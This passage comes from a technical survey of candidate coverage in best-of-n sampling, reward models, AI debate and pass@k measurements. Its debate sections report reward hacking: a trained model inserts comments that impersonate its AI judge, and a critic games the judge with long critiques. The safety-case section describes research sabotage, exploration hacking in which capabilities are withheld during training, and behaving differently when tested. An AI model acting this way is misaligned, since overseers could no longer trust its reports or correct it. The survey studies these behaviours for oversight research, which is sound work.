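The first term is nearly the same as the chance that no sample is good, since 0.99ⁿ is close to exp(−n/100). The sum is lowest at around 300 samples, and by 2,500 it no longer rules out any outcome. These are upper bounds, so a particular system may do better. However, Huang and colleagues also construct instances in which regret does grow in proportion to √(n × e²), up to logarithmic factors. They add that a designer may be unable to tell where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt.

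The requirement behind the table is demanding because it depends on the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities, which can be far greater than the average ratio. When only the average is small, in some instances best-of-n sampling has regret of order e^(2/3) for every choice of n, while the best possible algorithm achieves order e. For e = 0.02, these are 0.074 and 0.02, again ignoring constants.

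### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm that separates the number of samples from the degree of trust in the reward model. The designer sets a caution parameter, β, and each response gets a weight of max(0, (score − λ)/β). The algorithm draws n responses and finds the cutoff λ that makes their average weight 1. It aims to multiply the generating model's probability of returning each response by that response's weight. To do this, it draws fresh responses one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

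Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.55 and the weights are 0, 0, 0.5 and 3.5, so the algorithm aims to return the top response seven times out of eight. With β = 0.3, the cutoff falls to 0.23 and the algorithm aims to return the top response 56% of the time. Best-of-n sampling would always return the top response. The upper limit on the weights depends on β and not on n, so drawing more samples does not keep magnifying the reward model's errors.

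For every sufficiently large n, regret is at most √(C × e²) + β × C + e²/β, up to a constant factor. The best choice of β is √(e²/C), which makes the three terms equal and matches the lower limit apart from constants. For e² = 0.0004 and C = 100, β is 0.002 and each term is 0.2. If C is 10,000 instead, each term is 2, and the guarantee is useless for rewards between 0 and 1 because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. The algorithm handles reward-model errors as well as any algorithm can in the worst case, but it needs the generating model to give good responses often enough.

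Choosing β also requires C and e², which are usually unknown and vary by prompt. Suppose a designer sets β to 0.002, expecting 1% of responses to be good, but on some prompt only 0.1% are. Even with a perfect reward model and unlimited samples, the algorithm would return a good response only about half the time, because the cap on the weights prevents it from favouring good responses strongly enough. The algorithm also cannot decline to answer. If it accepts none of its n responses, it draws one more from the generating model and returns that without checking its score.

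Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and science questions. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Each method could use 8,192 samples per question. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to answering with a single sample.

| Reward model, smallest to largest | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
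|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Choosing among 8,192 answers with the weakest reward model was worse than taking the first one, but best-of-n was more accurate than InferenceTimePessimism when the strongest reward model was used. The comparison somewhat favours InferenceTimePessimism, because it used the best β found for each case while n stayed fixed for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues found that, in the ArmoRM scores for one problem, the best correct answer scored higher than every incorrect one, in which case drawing more samples can only help.

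### The dispute over whether best-of-n is optimal

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n sampling than the 2025 analysis, which Block co-wrote. They prove that, with a well-chosen n, no algorithm that samples and scores can beat best-of-n's worst-case guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor. The two results are compatible because they define success differently.

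Instead of average true reward, Sriraman and Block use the *win rate*, the probability that the returned response is better than a fresh one from the generating model, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's quality by how often it misorders two of the generating model's responses. Their reason is that reward models usually learn from comparisons, so an exact numerical reward may not exist. They also object that multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but leaves the choice of best-of-n sampling unchanged. (A defender of squared error could reply that the 2025 upper bounds for best-of-n apply to whichever rescaling of the scores gives the smallest error.)

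The win rate gives little weight to very rare, very good responses, which make best-of-n sampling suboptimal in the earlier analysis. Suppose no two responses are equally good. A policy that always answers from the best 1% wins 99.5% of comparisons, and one that always answers from the best 0.01% wins 99.995%. If only the best 0.01% are safe to use, the first policy gives a safe answer 1% of the time and the second always does, yet their win rates differ by about half a percentage point.

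Best-of-n sampling can have a high win rate even when no candidate is acceptable. With a perfect reward model and no ties, it beats a fresh response with probability n/(n + 1), which is about 99% for n = 100. This is true however bad the responses are, since the win rate only compares them with one another, so the guarantee doesn't require an acceptable candidate or ensure that one is returned.

When the true reward takes only two values, acceptable and unacceptable, the disagreement mostly disappears. Differences in win rate are then half the differences in average reward, and both papers conclude that best-of-n sampling is close to optimal if n is chosen well. Both also find that poor coverage limits every algorithm. In the lower bound of Sriraman and Block, the reward model again gives every response the same score, and the algorithm seldom returns a response from the small region where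 the good ones lie.

Sriraman and Block suggest returning a random response from the highest-scoring 1/M of the samples, so that performance doesn't fall as n grows. With M = 100 and 10,000 samples, the system picks from the top 100. This is easier to implement than InferenceTimePessimism, and they prove that it can achieve a far better win rate. However, the designer still has to choose M, and the choice depends on coverage. If one response in 1,000 is acceptable and M is 100, about a tenth of the top 1% is acceptable, so the system fails about 90% of the time even with perfect scores and unlimited samples.

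Many evaluations measure the win rate against a stronger model instead of the generating model. Sriraman and Block extend their proof to this case by assuming that the stronger model is at most L times as likely as the generating model to give any response. The reward-error term in the bound then grows by a factor of L. If the stronger model can give a response that the generating model never gives, no finite L exists and the theorem does not apply.

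### Why pairwise scores cannot show that every candidate is bad

In the instance with a perfect reward model, a designer could at least have added a rule to reject any candidate that scored 0. Most reward models do not offer such a clear signal, because people train them on comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one, and the reward model learns scores that predict these choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out its use for language models. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first is

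**P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).**

Adding a constant c to every score for one prompt leaves the difference between any two scores unchanged, since (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂, so every predicted preference stays the same. Training adjusts the scores only to make these predictions match the annotators' choices, so the data cannot determine c. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model, uses the same cancellation to eliminate a term that is hard to compute.

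Suppose the kitchen robot's only candidate plans are to microwave the metal bowl for ten seconds or for five minutes. Scores of 2 and 0 predict that 88% of annotators would prefer the shorter time, as do scores of 12 and 10 or −3 and −5. Two good plans, one slightly tidier than the other, could produce the same preferences and scores. The comparisons contain no information about whether either plan is safe, and a threshold at zero would accept or reject the metal-bowl plans depending on an arbitrary constant added to both scores.

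Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not solve this. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a neural network trained this way converges to the true reward as the data grow, but only up to an additive constant. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) also notes that Bradley–Terry scores that fit the preferences exactly are unique only up to such a constant. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own constant. In practice, a network's scores for different prompts are related because it uses the same weights for all of them, but the training objective does not make those scores comparable.

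None of this matters for ranking, because best-of-n sampling needs only the order of the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model that preserves the true order is good enough for choosing a response. But it does matter when a designer wants the system to refuse. The philosophers dealt with a bad lot by requiring that the best explanation also be good enough in absolute terms, and a Bradley–Terry score doesn't provide that standard.

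### Placing a safety threshold on such scores

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises adding a calibration step that turns reward scores into probabilities before they are used for safety decisions. This step requires examples that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and the comparisons don't contain that information. Calibration can make a threshold correct on average, as it does in conformal prediction. But calibration that uses only the score cannot correct a constant that differs from prompt to prompt, because it treats equal scores the same on every prompt.

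How much this matters depends on how widely the constants vary between prompts. Suppose that, before adding the prompt's constant, the top candidate scores 2 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not, and that the designer wants to accept 95% of the acceptable ones. If the constants follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, a threshold of about 1.2 does this and lets through only 1% of the unacceptable ones. If the standard deviation is 3, the threshold must be about −2.9, which lets through 84% of the unacceptable ones. The reward model ranks the candidates for each prompt equally well in both cases, so a test of ranking accuracy would not reveal the difference.

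Comparing responses to different prompts would help. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to restrict annotators to one prompt at a time, and they prove that comparisons across prompts make annotations more accurate under some assumptions about how quality varies. If enough of these comparisons connected all the prompts, a single unknown constant would remain for the whole dataset, and labelled examples could determine it. It is less clear what an annotator means by preferring a recipe to a proof, or whether such preferences reflect how safe the responses are.

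Sun and colleagues also propose replacing the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier that takes a single response and predicts whether it won its comparison. Adding a constant to this classifier's scores changes its predictions, so the scores have a fixed zero point. But that point is defined in terms of winning comparisons, and one response wins each comparison even when both are bad. If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, half of the responses win, whether the responses to that prompt are good or terrible.

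Annotators can report that neither answer is acceptable if the form lets them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes from people who compared two models' answers and could also choose "both are bad". They did so in 17.0% of votes and declared a tie in another 18.7%. A dataset that records only the preferred answer would have to discard the "both are bad" votes or count each as a win for one side. Either way, it would lose the evidence a reward model would need to learn when to reject every candidate. Some researchers do train reward models with a reject option, but a longer candidate list then gives the system more chances to accept a bad response by mistake.

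## What the case for debate assumes about the answers on offer

When the judge must name a winner, debate has the same problem as training a reward model on comparisons, because one side wins even when both answers are bad. The 2018 debate game relies on competition to prevent this. The debaters choose their own opening answers, and the hope is that those who play well enough will choose the best answer available.

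### Why good play should produce the best answer

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. If Alice, the first debater, answers "Alaska", the judge can't tell whether a better destination exists. Bob, the second debater, can then answer "Bali". If the judge can correctly rank any two destinations, Bob can beat any opening answer except the best by naming somewhere better, so Alice has to open with the best destination to avoid losing. She may argue that Bali is impossible because a passport won't arrive in time, and Bob may reply that the expedited service takes two weeks. But she may not switch to Hawaii, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The best answer therefore has to be among the opening answers.

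The argument is about a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. That hope depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say has to be tested for each setting.

They also give a mathematical version in which a fast algorithm H replaces the human judge. In a two-turn debate about a question q, Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and Alice wins if H(q, x, y) = 1. With perfect play, she wins exactly when

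**there exists an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1.**

With more turns, perfect play can settle harder questions, up to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. "There exists" covers every statement Alice could make, so the result can be proved without considering whether she would think of the winning one. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect practical systems to reach this limit.

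### What can go wrong when training stops early

Suppose that Hawaii is the best destination but both debaters always answer "Alaska", so each wins half the time. This is not an equilibrium, since either debater could win every debate by switching to Hawaii. But training adjusts a model using only the rewards for answers it has given. If each opening answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being Hawaii, there is an 82% chance that Hawaii never comes up in 100,000 debates, which contain 200,000 opening answers. Each debater would then keep winning half the time, although neither had ever tried the best answer.

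The user would probably not find out either. Irving and colleagues note that, after training, a system can skip the debate and return an opening answer. They list two separate hopes, that self-play can find approximate equilibria and that those equilibria are honest, and the argument depends on both.

### Experiments that supply the correct answer

Early experiments with realistic questions assigned answers to the debaters to test the judge's part of the argument. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, many of them competitive debaters, to debate questions about science-fiction stories. They took the questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with four options per question, and kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. They assigned one of these to each debater. The debaters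 could read the story and quote short passages from it, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations.

Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for one of the two answers and was assigned the wrong one half the time. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate and consultancy did equally well.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used QuALITY and gave one debater the correct answer and the other the best distractor. It kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. Language models judging the debates reached 76% accuracy, compared with 54% for consultancy and 48% without help. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 78% and 60%. When the debaters became more persuasive, the one with the correct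 answer gained more than its opponent did, so judges became more accurate. This is good evidence that a correct answer is easier to defend than an incorrect one, provided that a debater is defending it.

All these accuracies are conditional on one of the two answers being right and the other wrong. If debaters wrote their own answers, the formula would be

**accuracy = P(both right) + P(exactly one right) × judge's accuracy on those questions.**

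Suppose both debaters are right on 65% of questions, exactly one is right on 20%, and neither is right on 15%. A judge who picks the right answer in 84% of the cases where exactly one debater is right would score 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.84, or about 82%, and a perfect judge would score only 85%. The experiments estimate selection failure but exclude sampling failure by design, because one of the two answers is always right.

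Some recent studies use the same design. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned one true and one false statement about little-known technologies. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance.

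In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had one debater accuse the true culprit of a detective story and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches with devices such as jargon, padding or fallacies, without changing the evidence in the story. Across 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may show a smaller effect. If both debaters accused innocent people, such devices could still sway the judge, and neither debater would be presenting the true case for the judge to check them against.

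### Letting debaters choose their answers

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had pairs of strong models independently answer expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept the 620 cases in which exactly one model was right. Their formal setup explicitly requires the correct answer to be one of the two initial answers. The debaters chose what to argue, but the filter again removed every question on which both were wrong.

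The judges in this study were much weaker models, which answered only 19.6% of the questions correctly on their own. Standard debate raised this to 49.2%. Disagreement resolution, in which the two models look for the exact point they disagree on and may change their answers, raised it to 62.1%. A judge that always trusted the stronger model of each pair would have scored 64.6% on the same questions, but it wouldn't know in advance which model that was.

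Disagreement resolution depends heavily on the initial answers. At each turn, a model can keep its current answer or adopt the other's, so an answer that neither model gave at the start can't enter the discussion. The models agreed by the end in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The researchers excluded questions on which both models were wrong. If they had kept those questions, the models would probably have agreed confidently on wrong answers. The researchers do warn that models can reach a false consensus, which they call an agreement trap.

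### One answer and a critic

Another kind of debate has only one answer. One AI proposes it, a critic comments on it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. The judge can reject a wrong answer without having a better one to choose. An intermediate design from 2024, open debate, lets one debater choose its position and makes the other oppose it.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also let the critic decide whether to agree with the proposer. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the proposing models, working alone, failed to solve 26% to 40% of the time. Wrong answers were therefore common, and the researchers did not filter them out. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

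Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. In those three pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this rule as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

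### Debate training and reward hacking

These experiments used debate to judge answers from models whose training had finished. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model with rewards from an AI judge. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving its answers.

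In the August 2026 study, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The judge did not see the reference answers, which the researchers used to measure accuracy and, in a separate comparison run, to set the rewards in place of the judge.

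| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Reward from the reference answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the ordinary AI judge and training on the reference answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more useful that, with the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Without a critic, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, and Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments.

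The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem, including those Alice had solved correctly. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain. In the main experiment, Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on the judge rejecting Alice's answer, and late in training he rarely conceded.

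Even at her best, Alice got about a quarter of the problems wrong. Rejection was the only correct verdict on those answers, and a two-answer debate between copies of Alice could have helped only if one copy had found the right answer. Similarly, the critic can lower the reward for a wrong answer during training, but training can strengthen a right answer only if Alice sometimes writes it.

*Debate with self play best of n optimization* measures whether both the judge's verdicts and the proposer's answers improve. It imitates training by selecting the best of several samples. According to Kenton and colleagues, the study found that rounds of criticism improved accuracy, but that optimising the critic through self-play added little.

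### What a choice and a rejection each establish

In the earlier example, both debaters are right on 65% of questions, only one on 20% and neither on 15%. Suppose each debater is right on 75% of questions overall. In one system, the judge chooses between the two answers and is right in 84% of contested cases. In the other, the judge sees only Alice's answer with a critique, and accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

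| Result for 1,000 questions | Choice between two answers | Accept or reject one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer returned | 818 | 675 |
| Wrong answer returned | 182 | 75 |
| No answer returned | 0 | 250 |

Choosing produces more right answers, because a second debater sometimes succeeds where the first fails, but it also produces more than twice as many wrong ones. On the 150 questions that neither debater can answer, the first system always returns a wrong answer, while the second returns one 45 times. Which system is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

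A correct choice between two answers shows that the chosen one is better than the other. It shows that the chosen answer is right only if there is separate evidence that one of the two is right. A correct rejection shows that an answer is wrong, but it doesn't identify the right answer unless the question has only two possible answers. In the example, 75 of the 250 rejected answers were right, so a rejected answer has a 70% chance of being wrong.

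A guarantee about accepted claims can hold even if no right answer exists. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person accepts a claim only after it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most 20% for each of three checks, whatever happened in the earlier ones, a false claim passes all three at most 0.8% of the time. A failed check is weaker evidence because the person may have done it incorrectly, so the protocol uses a second limit for human mistakes.

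Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two of Alice's solutions, without a critic, and asked which was better. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than one that assessed a single solution, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. This fits the concern about forced choices, though a full debate between two answers might have worked better.

### The safety case sketch

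A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need if developers trained an AI through debate. Most of its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre.

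A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising above a set level, ε.
4. In its particular setting, a system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

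The sketch is meant to use prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks its argument into smaller claims and an estimator assigns each a probability. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves that an honest prover can always win if it can break the problem into solvable parts in a stable way, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even without stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with guarantees that hold in the worst case instead of on average.

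These protocols test whether one claim is correct, so they don't need a correct alternative. The sketch's expected outcome when the stability condition fails is no answer, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. But the proofs describe what good players can achieve, so a developer must still show that training has produced such players, which is what the first claim is meant to establish.

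Buhl and colleagues divide that claim into three parts: there is a pair of models that reaches equilibrium with realistic computing power, training has settled at a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium is approximately global. Rewards that level off are evidence for the second part but not the third. In the vacation example, the debaters who always answered "Alaska" had level rewards too.

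For the third part, the sketch requires *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. Its main concern is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a highly rewarded strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The question in this sketch is therefore whether training has tried the strategies that would produce an acceptable answer, rather than whether a given candidate set contains one.

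The paper says its authors "do not currently know how to get robust exploration guarantees" and calls this a major gap, but it suggests several approaches. A developer could draw many samples from a trusted model to estimate how much reward the debater should be able to find, but this would miss any strategy that the trusted model almost never samples. A developer could also keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly drops, she was probably not relying on Bob to hold back, unless Bob is still holding back. The paper expects that new methods for examining a model's internal workings will be needed. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a page from the institute's research agenda, still treats the withholding of capabilities during training as an open research problem.

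### When a model leaves answers out on purpose

A model that misses a good answer by chance will usually find it with enough samples, as on the hard prompts in the worked example at the start. The calculation there assumes that every sample has the same independent chance of success. If a model deliberately leaves an answer out, that chance could be normal on some questions and zero on others, where drawing more samples would not help. Candidate coverage estimated from test questions also might not hold in actual use, because the model could behave differently when it is being tested.

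Deliberate omission also means that a low average error rate doesn't make sabotage unlikely. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions per run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires 20 bad actions in one run. If errors are independent, a run has five bad actions on average, and the chance of reaching 20 is less than one in a million. But if errors are concentrated, one run in four could contain exactly 20 bad actions and the others none, and the average would still be 1%.

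Buhl and colleagues therefore assume every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and argue that the setting must make a small number of bad actions harmless. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from accumulating bad actions across runs. They admit copies of the same system might still coordinate without communicating.

Where a few errors could be catastrophic, one hope is to generate many candidate actions and use debate to judge them before the system acts. If each candidate has a 1% chance of being bad and the errors are independent, three candidates would all be bad in about one case in a million. But if the errors depend on the situation, all three could be bad in the same 1% of cases, and the extra candidates would not help.

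Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of deliberate errors by instructing Alice to give wrong final answers. Her accuracy started much lower than it had without the instruction, but training raised it to about the same peak, with or without a critic. The rewards evidently outweighed the instruction. But Alice must still have given some right answers early on, or training would have had none to reinforce. A model that had learned to withhold answers consistently would be a harder test, and the researchers leave experiments with learned misbehaviour to future work.

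### Theories that assume a correct first answer

"Multi-agent debate" usually refers to a method in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then typically vote. It differs from debate before a judge and is meant to improve accuracy. Some of the theory behind it explicitly states the condition that an acceptable answer must be among those generated.

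*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 analysis by Hu and others, separate from the MiRD paper. The analysis assumes an "initial correct seed", meaning that at least one model's first response fits the true underlying idea better than any false one. Under this and some further assumptions, discussion amplifies the correct response, and the final answer is more likely to be right than a majority vote on the first answers. Without a seed, the theorem does not guarantee an improvement.

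*Debate or Vote* (2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion without assuming a seed. It represents each model's beliefs as counts for each answer, and adds one to an answer's count whenever another model gives that answer. If a model is as confident in the right answer as its neighbours are on average, discussion does not change its expected confidence in that answer.

For example, suppose a model has 2 of its 10 counts on the right answer, so its confidence is 20%. Each of its five neighbours also has a 20% chance of answering correctly. On average one does, and the model's confidence becomes 3/15, still 20%. But 33% of the time none does, and confidence falls to 2/15, or 13%. Rounds in which two or more neighbours are right offset these losses, so discussion spreads bad first answers as well as good ones.

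*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) therefore recommends making the first answers more diverse, which raises the initial chance of success without changing how the discussion works. *When Debate Helps* (2026) measures how often the first answers include the correct one, and finds that this frequency limits how much debate can improve the result.

Yoa and colleagues assign a probability to a seed being present, instead of assuming that one always is. In their system, a lead model answers alone unless its confidence is low, in which case it consults other models. Let u be the share of questions on which it consults them, ρ the minimum probability that at least one of them then supplies a correct seed, and δ the minimum gain in accuracy from seeing one. If consulting others does no harm when no seed appears, the system's accuracy exceeds the lead model's by at least u × ρ × δ. This guaranteed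 gain is proportional to ρ, so with u = 0.4 and δ = 0.2, it falls from 4 percentage points when ρ is 0.5 to 0.8 points when ρ is 0.1.

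## Measurements of how often the candidates include an acceptable one

The proofs for conformal planning, best-of-n sampling and debate do not determine candidate coverage, so researchers have to estimate it. When a task has checkable answers, they draw many samples for each problem and count the problems for which at least one sample is correct.

### How pass@k works

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k samples is right, averaged over a set of problems. If the checker judges every sample accurately, pass@k is the candidate coverage of a system that draws k candidates.

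Researchers usually draw more samples than they need, say n, and work out what smaller sets would have contained. If c of the n samples for a problem are right, the estimate for that problem is

**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of k-sample sets that contain no right answer. With one right answer in ten samples and k = 5, 126 of the 252 possible sets miss it, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives only 41%, and this simpler formula is too low on average.

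If none of the samples is correct, the estimate is zero for every k, although the true chance may be higher. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time. In these studies, "unsolvable" means that the model did not solve the problem within the sampling budget.

The estimate also depends on the checker. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports faults in the checkers it used. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, the tests for 11.3% of the problems gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests rejected known correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was also given 10,000 attempts at each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It matched the answer key at least once on every problem but one,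 and the key for that problem was wrong.

These faults can make coverage look too low, while wrongly accepted answers inflate it, increasingly so as k grows. If a checker passes 1% of bad answers, a model that never answers correctly will appear to have solved 63% of the problems after 100 samples per problem.

### Having a right answer and selecting it

Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from a range of open models. Small models often had very low accuracy on the first attempt but much higher coverage, which is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct.

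| Model | Task | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |

At the time, the best system solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite in a single attempt. More samples did not always help. The Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts.

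For many models, each tenfold increase in samples added a similar amount of coverage. On a single problem with a fixed chance of success, coverage rises much faster once there are enough samples. The rise over a whole benchmark is probably slow because the benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, as in the worked example at the start.

Where tests or a proof checker can identify a right answer, higher coverage means more problems solved, but math word problems have no such tool at the time of use. Brown and colleagues tried a majority vote, a reward model and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores on 128 MATH problems. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, but the best success rate among the three methods rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. At 10,000 samples, the model had produced a right answer to 126 problems and the best method selected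 one for about 53, so sampling failed on two problems and selection failed on about 73. A majority vote cannot use the extra coverage because a right answer that appears only a few times in 10,000 samples is never the most common one.

Coverage also depends on generation settings such as the limit on response length. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, drew 64 samples per problem from small Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models on competition problems from 2026. In one of their tests, raising the limit increased pass@64 by more than fifty percentage points. A response that reaches the limit before stating an answer counts as wrong, so some apparent failures to generate a correct answer are responses that were cut off.

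Most of these measurements come from small open models, because drawing hundreds of samples per problem takes a lot of compute. The absolute rates are weak evidence of how often the strongest systems of late 2026 generate an acceptable candidate.

### Whether reinforcement learning narrows the candidates

Many current models gained much of their skill in mathematics and programming from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This raises accuracy on the first attempt, but researchers disagree about how it affects coverage when a system draws many samples.

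Training can raise the success rate per sample while lowering coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample succeeds. Suppose that the *base model*, the model before this training, has a 5% chance of success per sample on 90% of problems and no chance on the rest. Training raises the chance to 50% on 80% of problems and leaves no chance on the others. With four samples, coverage is 17% for the base model and 75% for the trained one. With 43 or more samples, the base model has higher coverage, which approaches 90% as the number of samples grows, while the trained model's coverage stays at 80%.

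Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models scored higher at small k, but base models scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. The table shows how coverage changed as the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from Omni-MATH.

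| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 training steps, pass@256 had barely fallen on the Omni-MATH test and had risen slightly on MATH500. By step 450, it had fallen on the Omni-MATH test by the equivalent of 43 of the 821 questions. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on MATH500, and three did so on the Omni-MATH test. These results are better evidence that prolonged training reduces coverage than that reinforcement learning in general does.

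Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19 of those same 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. These lists depend partly on chance. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem per sample has a 72% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, so two such runs of the same model would give different results for that problem 40% of the time.

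The trained model has better coverage at four options, so the crossing point hardly matters for a planner that writes that many. It does matter for systems that rely on hundreds of attempts to find rare solutions.

#### Stricter scoring

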